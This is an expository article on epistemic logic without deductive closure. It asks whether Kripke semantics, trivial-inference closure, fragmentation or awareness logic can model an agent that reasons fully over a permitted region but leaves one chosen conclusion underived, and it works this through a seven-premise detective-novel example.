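# Epistemic logics without deductive closure as models of selective non-inference

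## Deductive closure, explicit belief and the question of selective non-inference

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge, belief and related notions by formal means. Medieval logicians wrote down rules for reasoning about what people know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the modern subject began with work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and took its lasting form in Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Computer scientists and economists later took it up for practical reasons. As Reichgelt (1989) points out in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, a program that must coordinate with other agents has to predict what they will do, which depends on what they believe.

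Standard epistemic logic describes agents whose beliefs are deductively closed, meaning that they believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs, including all logical truths. Logicians call this logical omniscience. No person or machine is like that, and many systems now alter the standard theory to drop the assumption. Most of them describe agents who fall short of closure because they run out of time, memory or attention. A narrower question is whether any of these systems can describe an agent that holds a set of premises and reasons fully over one region of its knowledge, but still leaves one chosen conclusion underived.

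### Possible worlds and the truth condition for knowledge

A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence of the language is either true or false. In the standard theory, an agent's information rules out some worlds and leaves others open, and the agent knows whatever is true in all the open worlds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zoe, who has acute hearing but cannot see her yard. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which gives four possible worlds. In the actual world, there is a hen and no dog. The hen clucks all the time, so Zoe can rule out the two worlds without a hen. The dog never barks, even when it is in the yard, so she cannot tell the actual world from the one with both animals. She knows that there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because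 only one of them does.

A Kripke model makes the idea exact. It consists of a set of worlds W, an accessibility relation R between worlds, and a valuation that fixes which atomic sentences are true at which worlds. To write wRw′ is to say that the agent, in world w, cannot rule out world w′. The logical connectives behave normally at each world: ¬φ is true where φ is not true, and φ∧ψ is true where φ and ψ both are. The truth condition for knowledge is then:

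Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world w′ such that wRw′.

Belief has the same truth condition as knowledge but uses a different accessibility relation. Zoe's knowledge never excludes the actual world, so what she knows is true. Beliefs can be false, so the relation for belief need not connect a world to itself.

Two principles hold in every Kripke model, whatever the relation. The first is the distribution axiom, usually called K:

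K(φ→ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)

In normal epistemic logics, an agent that knows a conditional and its antecedent also knows its consequent. These logics also have the rule of necessitation, which allows the step from φ to Kφ whenever φ is a theorem, that is, provable without premises. The rule therefore makes the agent know every logical truth, but not every truth.

### Why omniscience follows

Logical omniscience follows from the truth condition. Suppose that at world w the agent knows φ₁, …, φₙ, which together entail ψ. By the truth condition, φ₁, …, φₙ are all true at every world accessible from w. The laws of logic hold at these worlds, so ψ is also true at each of them, and by the truth condition the agent knows ψ at w. When n is zero, the same reasoning shows that the agent knows every valid sentence, meaning every sentence that is true at all worlds in all models.

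The argument makes no assumption about the accessibility relation R. Logicians can place conditions on R to make knowledge imply truth, or to give the agent insight into its own knowledge, but *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* stresses that closure under implication and knowledge of valid formulas hold under every such condition. A remedy therefore has to change something other than R. Impossible-worlds semantics, for instance, admits worlds where the laws of logic may fail, while awareness logic keeps the ordinary worlds and lets the agent explicitly know only those sentences that are also on a separate list.

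Reichgelt notes a further problem for logics of belief. If an agent's beliefs contradict one another, no possible world makes them all true, so no world is accessible. Every sentence is then trivially true at all accessible worlds, and the agent believes everything. Many logics of belief avoid this by requiring at least one accessible world, which rules out inconsistent beliefs.

### The forms of closure

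Logical omniscience is a set of properties, and a system can lose some and keep others. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, distinguishes seven of them, five of which matter most for what follows.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of all valid sentences | If φ is valid, the agent knows φ. |
| Closure under logical implication | If the agent knows φ, and φ entails ψ, the agent knows ψ. |
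| Closure under known implication | If the agent knows φ and knows φ→ψ, the agent knows ψ. |
| Closure under logical equivalence | If the agent knows φ, and φ and ψ are logically equivalent, the agent knows ψ. |
| Closure under conjunction | If the agent knows φ∧ψ, the agent knows φ and knows ψ. |

Logical implication covers every connection that logic supplies, including ones no one has noticed, while known implication covers only conditionals the agent already holds. Someone can know the axioms of arithmetic but not a consequence that may take centuries to prove, which counts against closure under logical implication. A counterexample to closure under known implication is much harder to imagine, since a person would need to have both "if it rained, the match is off" and "it rained" in mind without concluding that the match is off.

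Jago calls closure under entailment the strongest of the properties and says that it implies all the others. This is true if entailment can be from several known sentences taken together, but false if it must be from a single known sentence, as in the table. Suppose an agent believes exactly what follows from p alone or from p→q alone. It believes all valid sentences and every consequence of each of its beliefs, but it does not believe q. Closure under known implication is therefore a separate requirement, because it involves combining two beliefs.

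The same goes for conjunction. The property in the table covers the step from φ∧ψ to each conjunct. The step from φ and ψ to φ∧ψ is a different one, called adjunction, and the agent that never pools its beliefs cannot always take it.

Two properties of logical omniscience, knowledge of all valid sentences and closure under known implication, together imply the rest. If φ₁, …, φₙ entail ψ, then the conditional φ₁→(φ₂→ … →(φₙ→ψ)) is valid, so an agent with the first property knows it. If the agent also knows φ₁, …, φₙ, closure under known implication lets it remove the antecedents one at a time until it knows ψ. Any system that avoids omniscience must therefore give up at least one of the two properties, and many give up more. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), for example, presents an awareness logic in which an agent's explicit knowledge is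 closed under neither logical implication nor logical equivalence.

### Explicit and implicit belief

Hintikka acknowledged in 1962 that a person who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", particularly if the two sentences are complicated (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He nevertheless kept his rules and defended them by reinterpreting what they express. He held that if someone can show a man, by an argument he would accept, that q follows from what he says he knows, the man cannot reasonably go on saying that he does not know whether q. Hintikka called such a position "indefensible", and on his interpretation the rules determine which positions are indefensible in this sense.

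The defence drew two objections. Roderick Chisholm replied that the man's fault, if any, is failing to draw the consequence, and that the statement reporting his ignorance may be true. Jago argues that the test of an acceptable argument does not match the logic in either direction. Almost anyone accepts, with hardly any argument, that nothing is red and green all over at once, yet this is not a theorem of epistemic logic. Conversely, some sentences follow from what a person knows but are too long for anyone to read. If the test is changed to require only a proof of q, the claim becomes merely that q is provable, which nobody doubted. Even a successful defence would settle only what a reasoner ought to conclude, not how to describe a reasoner that does not conclude it.

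By the 1970s Hintikka had changed his approach. His 1975 paper *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, reprinted as Hintikka (1989), calls the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken". The assumption is hard to defend by claiming that the conclusion of a valid argument is already contained in the premises, so that deduction never yields anything new. Jago observes that mathematicians around the world learned something when the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared, although the theorem had followed from their axioms all along.

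Computer scientists had their own reasons to avoid assuming logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention cryptography, where the security of a system can depend on an adversary's inability to factor a large number. The factors follow from the number by arithmetic, so a logically omniscient adversary would already know them, and the logic would be useless for describing the system. Game theorists face a similar problem when they ask what players will do if an equilibrium is hard to compute. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* offers its logics explicitly for humans or machines with limited reasoning capabilities.

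Most later work takes its terms from *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque 1984). Levesque wanted a notion of belief better suited to knowledge bases, the stores of sentences from which a reasoning program works. An agent's explicit beliefs are those it actually holds and can use. Its implicit beliefs are whatever follows from its information, whether or not it has drawn the conclusion. On this reading, the standard theory correctly describes implicit belief, and a logic of explicit belief remains to be found.

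The difference between implicit and explicit belief shows up in ordinary speech. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) give the example of being asked whether 97 is a prime number. Most people who can answer correctly do so only after some thought, and the longer they take, the less willing they are to claim that they knew it all along. They say that they worked it out and know it now. The calculation made their implicit belief explicit.

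*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) defines explicit and implicit belief using each agent's belief base, a set of sentences that need not be deductively closed. The formula Eφ, "the agent explicitly believes φ", is true exactly when φ is in the base. A state is possible for the agent if it makes every sentence in the base true. Iφ, "the agent implicitly believes φ", is true exactly when φ holds in all such states that also fit the common ground, the information that all the agents share. In one example, an agent's base contains only p, and the common ground contains p→q. Both p and q are true in every remaining state, so the agent implicitly believes p∧q. It explicitly believes neither q nor p∧q, since neither is in its base.

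### Selective non-inference

An agent can have many implicit beliefs that are not explicit, for many different reasons. Selective non-inference is one such case, in which the agent holds premises that imply a specified sentence, called the forbidden conclusion, and reasons fully elsewhere but does not derive that sentence. The permitted region is the part of the agent's knowledge in which it is meant to reason fully. A reader of a detective novel who follows every clue, but does not want to work out who the murderer is before the last chapter, is aiming for selective non-inference.

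Asked about the forbidden conclusion, such an agent would answer "I don't know". Other agents give the same answer for quite different reasons.

Zoe gives that answer about the dog because she lacks information, which she could get by looking out of the window but not by thinking. Her case fits the usual formal definition, on which an agent is ignorant whether φ is true if φ is true in one accessible world and false in another. Selective non-inference does not fit the definition, because the premises already exclude every world in which the forbidden conclusion is false.

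Some agents cannot answer a question because they do not grasp it. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England. William could consider whether England would avoid a war with France, but he could not even begin to reason about whether it would avoid a nuclear war, because he had no concept of one. The novel reader, by contrast, understands what it would mean for the gardener to be the murderer, and may hold several beliefs of the form "if this is so, the gardener did it".

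General inability is harder to separate from selective non-inference, because it too can leave an agent with all the premises and no conclusion. But general inability extends to similar problems. Someone who needs time to see that 97 is prime will also need time for 89, and an adversary who cannot factor one large number cannot factor others like it. In selective non-inference, the agent must carry out inferences of the same kind and length as those it omits everywhere in the permitted region. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, hold that the basic problem of omniscience concerns arbitrary agents and knowledge as such. Their version of the problem is closer to the present one than any version about limited resources, since the agent need not be a weak reasoner.

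*Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014) contains a formal case very close to selective non-inference. Its agent believes φ→ψ for one reason and φ for another, but does not believe ψ. The theory permits this because the agent cannot combine separate reasons, although beliefs that rest on a single reason are closed under modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and φ→ψ to ψ. The paper describes the agent as not yet having done enough inferencing, whereas in selective non-inference the conclusion has to stay underived however long the agent reasons in the permitted region.

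Finally, an agent may draw the conclusion and keep quiet about it. To a questioner this can look like selective non-inference, but the agent has different explicit beliefs and can do different things with them. Suppose the novel reader also believes that if the gardener did it, the nephew is innocent. She can use the conclusion that the gardener did it to infer that the nephew is innocent, or to decide to bet a friend that he is, only if she has drawn that conclusion.

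### The test example

Seven premises are enough to put the question to any of these systems:

a, b, a→c, b→d, (c∧d)→f, c→g, g→f

The forbidden conclusion is f, and the permitted sentences are c, d, g and c∧d. In the detective novel, a might be "the gardener's boots are wet" and b "someone forced the study window from outside". Then c is "the gardener was out during the storm", d is "the murderer came in from the garden", g is "the gardener lied about his evening", and f is "the gardener is the murderer". The conditionals are weakly supported, but the reader believes them.

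The premises lead to f by two routes. The shorter takes three steps, each an application of modus ponens:

1. From a and a→c, infer c.
2. From c and c→g, infer g.
3. From g and g→f, infer f.

The longer takes four, with one step of adjunction:

1. From a and a→c, infer c.
2. From b and b→d, infer d.
3. From c and d, infer c∧d.
4. From c∧d and (c∧d)→f, infer f.

Both routes pass through c, but a system cannot stop them there, because c is permitted, as is everything else up to the last step of each route. An agent that meets the requirements is therefore one application of modus ponens away from f on each route, so the system has to block both the step from g and the step from c∧d. These inferences have the same form as ones it has to allow, since g follows from c and c→g in the same way that f follows from g and g→f.

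The standard theory fails the test. The example has six atomic sentences and so 64 possible combinations of truth values. Only one combination makes all seven premises true, and it makes every atomic sentence true, including f. If an agent believes the premises, every world accessible to it has this combination, so the agent also believes f. The agent could fail to believe f only if f were false in some accessible world. But at least one of a, a→c, c→g and g→f is false in any such world, so the agent would no longer believe that premise.

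A successful model must therefore meet three conditions. The agent explicitly believes all seven premises. It also explicitly believes c, d, g and c∧d, having inferred them from the premises. And it does not explicitly believe f, even though f remains among its implicit beliefs. Not believing f is different from believing ¬f, which would make the agent's beliefs inconsistent. A stricter version of the third condition would also exclude explicit belief in formulas such as ¬¬f and a∧f, since an agent that believed one of these but not f would meet the condition as worded but defeat its purpose.

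In Lorini's notation the target is If ∧ ¬Ef, which his semantics can represent with a belief base that contains the seven premises and the four permitted sentences but not f. However, the base is only a list. It records that the agent has g and lacks f, but does not specify what kind of reasoning would lead an agent to g and stop short of f.

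## Why an agent cannot hold the premises, draw every easy inference and still lack the conclusion

An agent that draws every easy inference will also reach the conclusions of the hard ones, because a hard inference is a series of easy ones. So no agent can draw every easy inference and miss some of the hard ones, although that is a natural way to describe a competent but limited reasoner. The description would not fit selective non-inference anyway, since f is only three easy steps from the premises of the test example.

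### The three requirements and the proof

In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper (2019) define easy, or "trivial", inferences using a set R of inference rules and a number n. A sentence q is a trivial consequence of a set of sentences if q can be inferred from the set in at most n applications of the rules in R. They leave R and n open because an inference that is trivial for an experienced logician may be hard for a first-year student. No inference is trivial if n is 0, while everything the rules can reach is trivial if n has no limit.

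Let Γ be a set of premises from which the rules in R lead to f, and let n be at least 1. The requirements are then:

1. The agent explicitly believes every sentence in Γ.
2. The agent explicitly believes every trivial consequence of what it explicitly believes.
3. The agent does not explicitly believe f.

No agent can meet all three. To see why, write out a derivation of f from Γ as a list of lines q₁, …, qₘ. The last line is f, and each line either belongs to Γ or follows from earlier lines by one application of a rule. Induction along the list shows that an agent that meets the first two requirements believes every line:

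- Suppose that the agent believes all the lines before qᵢ.
- If qᵢ belongs to Γ, the agent believes it by requirement 1.
- If qᵢ follows from earlier lines by one application of a rule, it is a trivial consequence of sentences the agent believes, because n is at least 1. The agent then believes it by requirement 2.

The agent therefore believes f, which contradicts requirement 3. Bjerring and Skipper call this the collapse result because closure under trivial consequence collapses into closure under everything R can prove. In *Problems in Epistemic Space*, Bjerring had already used induction on the length of proofs to prove a similar result about the worlds in a model.

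Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, and Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, consider an agent that believes the premises of a derivation made up of easy steps but not its conclusion. At the first line the agent does not believe, it already believes everything needed to derive that line, so it has failed to take a single easy step. Rasmussen adds that the same reasoning applies to impossible worlds and to the sentence lists of awareness logic, so neither device can give an agent all the easy consequences of its beliefs without the hard ones.

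In the test example, let R contain modus ponens and adjunction, and let n be 1. The agent believes the seven premises by requirement 1. Since it believes a and a→c, it must also believe c by requirement 2, and it must believe d in the same way. Once it believes c, g is a trivial consequence of its beliefs, and once it believes g, so is f. An agent that stopped after one round of inferences would believe c and d but not g, and so would violate requirement 2, which applies to new beliefs as well as old ones.

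The shorter derivation of f uses only modus ponens. An agent that knew no logical truths would still believe f if its beliefs were closed under known implication, so a system that passes the test must specifically lack this form of closure.

### Whether every single step is trivial

The proof assumes that one application of any rule in R counts as trivial. Bjerring and Skipper find this plausible for standard rules such as modus ponens, adjunction and double negation elimination, which leads from ¬¬φ to φ. Jago argues for it from an example. Someone who knows that it is sunny, and knows that Billy Bragg is on the stereo, learns nothing new by joining the two with "and". If that is due to the meaning of "and", the basic rules for the other connectives should be just as uninformative, because they are related to the meanings of those connectives in the same way. Yet together these rules are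 enough to derive every consequence in classical logic.

One could reply that triviality comes in degrees. Jago grades inferences by the size of the smallest proof that exposes a contradiction between the premises and the denial of the conclusion. The step from A∧B to A gets 2, modus ponens 3 and the step from ¬(A∧B) to ¬A∨¬B 7. Caret's *Simple Semantics for Logics of Indeterminate Epistemic Closure* counts the lines of the shortest derivation in an axiomatic system, which gives modus ponens 3 and the step from φ→ψ and ψ→χ to φ→χ 7. Neither scale helps with the test example, because any threshold that admits modus ponens lets the agent reach f, and any threshold that excludes it also stops the agent from reaching c.

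Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, describes a version of requirement 2 that does not collapse. It covers only inferences that take no effort, such as repeating a sentence or passing from a conjunction to one of its parts. Small efforts can add up over a long series of steps, but here there is no effort to add up, and the parts of the parts of a conjunction are already parts of the whole. An agent can meet this version without believing f, but only because it requires so little. None of the seven premises is a conjunction, so an agent that made only these effortless inferences would infer nothing new from them, not even c.

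A more technical doubt is that the induction does not apply directly to proofs that use temporary assumptions. In many textbook systems, a reasoner may assume something, draw consequences from it and then discharge the assumption, but the lines in between are not beliefs. Bjerring sets such systems aside but sees no reason why his results should not extend to them. This does not affect the test example, because neither route to f uses a temporary assumption.

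### Believing a conclusion and being able to infer it

Bjerring and Skipper argue that competence depends on what the agent can infer, not on what it already believes, as it does under Requirement 2. Their test is whether an agent that believes p can immediately answer "yes" when asked whether q, a trivial consequence of p, is true. The agent can pass without having believed q beforehand, because the question may prompt it to infer q. They build a logic of reasoning steps on this idea.

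If requirement 2 asks only for the ability to infer, the conflict disappears. An agent can believe g and g→f, be able to infer f, and not have done so. In Bjerring's example, he knows that it has started to rain and that if it rains he will get wet, but he is too distracted by a passing car to conclude that he will get wet. He is still able to draw that conclusion.

However, this is too weak for selective non-inference. An agent that passed the test for f would infer f as soon as someone asked about it, so the novel reader would avoid the conclusion only until someone mentioned the gardener. An agent that still doesn't infer f when asked must either be unable to take this one step or be able to take it and refrain.

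Jago thinks that explicit belief is too narrow a notion to settle the matter. A person who makes plans for next week believes that the world will not end before then, although they have never thought about it. Jago calls such beliefs implicit. His sense of the word is narrower than the one used here, because it excludes remote consequences. His test, which he admits is fallible, is whether a sincere and attentive person would assent if asked. Trivial consequences seem to pass this test. But Bjerring and Skipper's point applies here too, because a prompt "yes" may express either a belief the person already had or one formed in response to the question.

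No finite reasoner can meet Requirement 2. Adjunction leads from p to p∧p, then to (p∧p)∧p, and so on, so an agent that explicitly believed every result would need infinitely many explicit beliefs. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, calls having limited time and cognitive capacity the "finitary predicament". Even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe would face it. Ordinary reasoners fall much further short. Solaki cites evidence that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning tasks, and stresses that even single deductive steps take time and effort.

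Cherniak also rejects the opposite extreme, that a believer need not infer anything. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and that if it rains the dam will break, but never concludes that the dam will break, even while standing below it and wanting to live. A person who never drew such conclusions could not act on any beliefs, and there would be no reason to attribute beliefs to them. Cherniak therefore requires an agent to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate, meaning those that, according to its beliefs, would help satisfy its desires.

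Selective non-inference is compatible with this condition. The novel reader wants the ending to surprise her, so the inference she omits is not an appropriate one for her. But the condition also allows her to miss g, so it cannot explain why an agent would take every step except the last.

### Epistemic oversights

The collapse result implies that every agent that is not logically omniscient fails to know some trivial consequence of what it knows. Jago calls such a failure an epistemic oversight. He writes about knowledge but holds that almost everything he says also applies to belief. Oversights are puzzling because they must exist, yet attributing a particular one to somebody seems to amount to calling them irrational.

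Jago compares this to the sorites paradox, in which a series of tiny changes leads from a case where a vague word clearly applies to one where it clearly doesn't. A party guest who takes 3 sweets from a box is not greedy, and one who takes 1,000 is, but nobody can say which sweet makes the difference. Jago thinks that an agent's knowledge likewise ends somewhere along a proof, at a step nobody can identify. He holds that if A follows trivially from what an agent determinately knows, it is never determinate that the agent fails to know A. People are entitled to assert only what is determinate, so they can say that an agent has oversights but can never say what they are.

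His formal models include impossible worlds, where a sentence may be true, false or unsettled. He excludes worlds whose contradictions are too easy to expose. If A is a trivial consequence of Γ, the argument is as follows:

1. The agent determinately knows every sentence in Γ, so all of Γ is true at every world accessible to it.
2. A is not false at any of these worlds, because the contradiction with Γ would be too easy to expose. At each of them, A is either true or unsettled.
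3. The agent's accessibility relation has a family of alternatives, which are different ways of making its vague state of knowledge precise. One alternative keeps only those accessible worlds where A is true.
4. On that alternative, the agent knows A. Only what holds on every alternative is determinate, so it is not determinate that the agent fails to know A.

The result is that if △KB holds for every B in Γ, then ¬△¬KA, where △ means "it is determinate that". Caret derives the same principle without impossible worlds and gives axioms for it. He also suggests that people are tempted to think knowledge is closed under trivial steps because they wrongly infer "it is determinate that knowledge does not fail at this step" from "it is not determinate that knowledge fails at this step".

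Bjerring and Skipper agree that oversights exist but reject Jago's thesis that they are always indeterminate. If competence is the ability to infer, an agent can have a determinate oversight and still be competent, so the thesis is unnecessary. They also think the comparison with the sorites paradox assumes the indeterminacy it should support. Unless oversights are indeterminate, nothing prevents us from saying exactly where in a proof the agent's knowledge ends.

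Bjerring and Skipper's counterexample is an artificial agent that believes only p₁, p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃ and so on up to pₖ₋₁→pₖ, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, which it does not believe, so it has an oversight that anyone can identify. Yet if someone asks about p₂, the agent will answer "yes". Bjerring and Skipper can explain this answer by an inference, whereas the claim that the agent's earlier lack of belief was indeterminate does not explain it.

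Bjerring and Skipper extend the argument to a longer series of questions. Suppose that a competent agent says "yes" to each trivial consequence of its beliefs in turn. Each answer is good evidence that the agent believes the sentence, but because it is not omniscient, it must fail to believe at least one of them. Jago would have to say that some of the evidence is lost during the questioning, and they see no reason why it should be.

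The counterexample succeeds for explicit belief, at least when the agent is a program with a stored list of sentences, because the list determines what the agent believes. The counterexample is less convincing against Jago's wider notion of belief, because the agent would assent to p₂ if asked, so by his test it may already have believed p₂.

### An oversight chosen in advance

In Jago's cases, nobody has decided where the agent's knowledge stops. In selective non-inference, the choice of f and of the permitted sentences places the oversight at the last step of each route, so the comparison with vague words counts against his thesis. If the host of the party announces that anyone who takes more than five sweets is greedy, "greedy" has a sharp boundary for the evening. Naming f also sets a sharp boundary, so an agent that meets the three conditions of the test determinately does not explicitly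 believe f.

Jago's models cannot represent an agent that holds the premises, draws every easy inference and still lacks the conclusion. If modus ponens counts as trivial, △Kg and △K(g→f) together imply ¬△¬Kf, so an agent that determinately knows g and g→f does not determinately fail to know f. The models do allow an agent to know g and g→f but not f, provided it is indeterminate whether the agent knows f. But then nobody could justifiably say that the agent met these conditions. The wider notion of belief does not save the thesis either, because an agent that sincerely answers "I don't know" when asked about f does not assent to f.

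Jago could still say that a determinate oversight makes an agent irrational. This is plausible for someone who has g and g→f in plain view, tries to work out whether f is true, and cannot. But in *Feasible Inferences* (1981), Cherniak argues that the logical competence required of a rational agent has a cluster structure, so that an agent must be able to make some inferences but can be unable to make others. On that view, a single missing step does not make an agent irrational. The harm it does depends on what the conclusion is for. The person below the dam could drown because they missed one conclusion, while the novel reader loses nothing by not identifying the murderer.

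### Sentences that carry the conclusion

Requirement 3 rules out only belief in the sentence f itself, so an agent could meet it and still believe ¬¬f or f∧a. Hoek reports wide agreement that anyone who believes a conjunction also believes its parts. For example, a person who believed "the gardener is the murderer and his boots are wet" could hardly claim not to know who the murderer is.

A less obvious example uses disjunctions. Let k be an unrelated sentence, such as "the butler is left-handed". Neither f∨k nor f∨¬k implies f by itself, but together they do. If k is true, f∨¬k is true only if f is, and if k is false, f∨k is true only if f is.

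An agent can reach all these sentences without ever believing f. If f→x is a logical truth, the agent can chain it with g→f to get g→x, and then use g to infer x.

| What the agent believes | How it gets there without believing f | What remains to reach f |
|---|---|---|
| ¬¬f | Infer g→¬¬f from g→f, then use g | Double negation elimination |
| f∧a | Infer g→(f∧a) from g→f and a, then use g | Taking one part of a conjunction |
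| f∨k and f∨¬k | Infer g→(f∨k) and g→(f∨¬k) from g→f, then use g twice | Considering the cases k and ¬k |
| c→f | Chain c→g and g→f | Modus ponens with c |

Blocking the last step of the two original routes is therefore not enough. For instance, the final row adds a third route to f that uses neither step.

Deciding what else to forbid is difficult. A ban on every sentence equivalent to f excludes ¬¬f but not f∧a. A ban on every sentence that alone implies f excludes both, but leaves the two disjunctions. A ban on every set of sentences that jointly imply f would exclude the disjunctions as a pair, but also g together with g→f, both of which the agent has to believe.

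The agent's required beliefs, g and g→f, fit the same pattern. The sentence g implies f∨g, and g→f is equivalent to f∨¬g, so these beliefs already supply a pair of disjunctions with g in place of k. Logical strength alone cannot distinguish the pairs to forbid from the pair to keep, so a system has to use something else, perhaps their wording, their subject matter or how the agent arrived at them.

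An agent that treats equivalent sentences as the same belief, and believes the parts of every conjunction it believes, must believe every consequence of each single belief. As Hoek points out, φ is equivalent to φ∧ψ whenever φ entails ψ. In the test example, adjunction turns g and g→f into the single belief g∧(g→f), which is equivalent to g∧f, so the agent must believe f. A system that groups equivalent sentences together to exclude ¬¬f must therefore restrict adjunction or the step from a conjunction to its parts.

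### The ways out

Since f has to stay out, something else in the argument must give way.

The agent could give up some of the premises. Without g→f and (c∧d)→f, it can draw every trivial inference from the other five and still have all four permitted sentences. But f no longer follows from what it believes. The agent lacks f because it is missing information, like Zoe with the dog, so this is no longer a case of selective non-inference.

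The agent could instead keep all seven premises and give up some of the steps. Dropping a whole rule does not work, because without modus ponens the agent loses c, and without adjunction it loses c∧d but can still reach f by the shorter route. The same rule yields both g and f, so the exception has to depend on something besides the form of the inference, such as the resulting sentence or the number of steps already taken.

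The last possibility is to divide the agent's beliefs into parts, each closed under trivial steps, so that no part holds all the premises needed for f. The agent then believes every premise, but the proof fails because each step can only combine premises from the same part. Jago quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis explained that different fragments of his beliefs came into action in different situations. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), Cherniak also connects the compartmentalization of beliefs with how human memory works.

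Hoek objects that separate fragments do not constrain one another, so an agent could believe φ in one and ¬φ in another. An agent whose beliefs are divided to keep it from inferring f might even come to believe ¬f in one fragment without noticing a conflict. Jago accepts that fragments describe cases like Lewis's, but not that they explain why people in general fall short of omniscience. Someone working on a hard derivation may write all the premises on one page, and so hold them in one frame of mind, yet still not see most of what follows. This objection matters less when the division has to block only one conclusion, but the division works only as long as the agent never considers g and g→f together.

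## Awareness logic: knowledge filtered by a list of sentences or concepts

An agent that believes g and g→f but not f must make an exception to modus ponens, and the exception cannot depend on the form of the inference. Awareness logic makes it depend on the conclusion. The agent implicitly believes everything that follows from its information, but explicitly believes only the consequences that are also in a separate set, called its awareness set.

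### The logic of general awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced this approach in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. Their logic of general awareness adds one component to a Kripke model, a function 𝒜 that assigns a set of sentences 𝒜(w) to each world w. The result is an awareness structure. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the truth conditions for implicit knowledge (written I here), awareness (A) and explicit knowledge (E):

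- Iφ has the standard truth condition for knowledge: φ is true at every accessible world.
- Aφ is true at w if and only if φ is in 𝒜(w).
- Eφ is true at w if and only if Iφ and Aφ are both true at w.

The definitions also work for belief, with different conditions on the accessibility relation R. Adding Eφ ↔ (Iφ∧Aφ) to the standard axioms for I axiomatizes the logic. There are no axioms for A alone, because the awareness set can be any set of sentences.

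The awareness set can therefore ignore logical structure. In *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) suggests using this freedom to model order effects. People who search online usually stop at the first satisfactory result, so what they become aware of depends on the order of the results. An awareness set that contains φ∧ψ but not ψ∧φ could represent such an effect.

Fagin and Halpern left the meaning of "aware" open. Halpern and Rêgo mention two readings, that the agent is familiar with every atomic sentence in φ or that it can compute the truth value of φ within a certain time. On any reading, only the awareness set separates explicit from implicit knowledge, so the agent explicitly knows a consequence of its information if and only if that consequence is in the set, however long or short the derivation.

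### An arbitrary list

The logic of general awareness passes the test. Let w be a world where all six atomic sentences of the test example are true, and let w be the only world accessible from w. Let 𝒜(w) consist of the seven premises and c, d, g and c∧d. The agent then explicitly believes these eleven sentences. It believes f only implicitly, because f is true at w but not in 𝒜(w).

A larger set gives the agent a much larger permitted region. Let 𝒜(w) contain every sentence built from a, b, c, d and g with the logical connectives, together with the two premises that mention f. The agent now explicitly believes everything that its information implies about those five atoms. It still does not explicitly believe f, ¬¬f, f∧a or c→f, because none of these is in the set, so it also meets the stricter version of the third condition. Whoever wrote the set left out the sentences that convey the conclusion,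 and the agent itself has no rule for identifying them.

Any awareness set that passes the test must, oddly, contain g→f without containing f. It must contain g→f because the agent explicitly believes that premise. If it also contained f, the agent, who already believes f implicitly, would believe it explicitly too. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, notes more generally that explicit belief is closed under known implication whenever the awareness set contains all the parts of the sentences in it.

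This is hard to accept if being aware of a sentence means being able to think about it. The novel reader could think "if the gardener lied about his evening, he is the murderer" but not "the gardener is the murderer". Interpreting awareness in terms of computing time avoids this difficulty, since a conditional can be easier to evaluate than its consequent. But we then have to explain why f takes the agent too long when g, which comes from the same kind of step, does not.

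### Awareness built from concepts

Most later work restricts the awareness set. Under atom-generated awareness, an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every atomic sentence in it. The atoms represent concepts. William III, for instance, was not aware of any sentence about nuclear war, simple or complex. Models usually also give the agent the same awareness set at every accessible world, so that it knows what it is aware of.

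An agent of this kind reasons perfectly within its vocabulary. If its explicit beliefs entail ψ and it is aware of every atom in ψ, it also explicitly believes ψ. It explicitly believes nothing outside that vocabulary, not even logical truths. An agent that is aware of g but not of f believes g∨¬g but not f∨¬f. It can also believe g without believing the equivalent sentence g∧(f∨¬f).

In the test example, everything depends on whether the vocabulary includes f.

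| Awareness set | Premises explicitly believed | Permitted sentences explicitly believed | Is f explicitly believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven listed sentences | All seven | All four | No |
| Every sentence built from a, b, c, d, g and f | All seven | All four | Yes |
| Every sentence built from a, b, c, d and g | Five | All four | No |

If the vocabulary includes f, the agent is logically omniscient about the whole example. If f is missing, the agent loses not only f but also the premises g→f and (c∧d)→f, which contain it. Every disguised form of f is lost too, so there is no need to decide which sentences express the conclusion. But the five remaining premises do not imply f, so this is not selective non-inference.

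The agent keeps the permitted sentences because none of them contains f. The agent loses more when the forbidden conclusion shares its concepts with sentences it needs. If f were the conjunction a∧g, for instance, an agent could be unaware of f only by being unaware of a or g, and would therefore lose a premise or a permitted sentence.

Schipper doubts that awareness of each atom should guarantee awareness of every sentence built from those atoms, since a person may have several thoughts and be unable to connect them. Selective non-inference requires this inability to connect g with g→f, but atom-generated awareness rules it out.

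### Unawareness in economics

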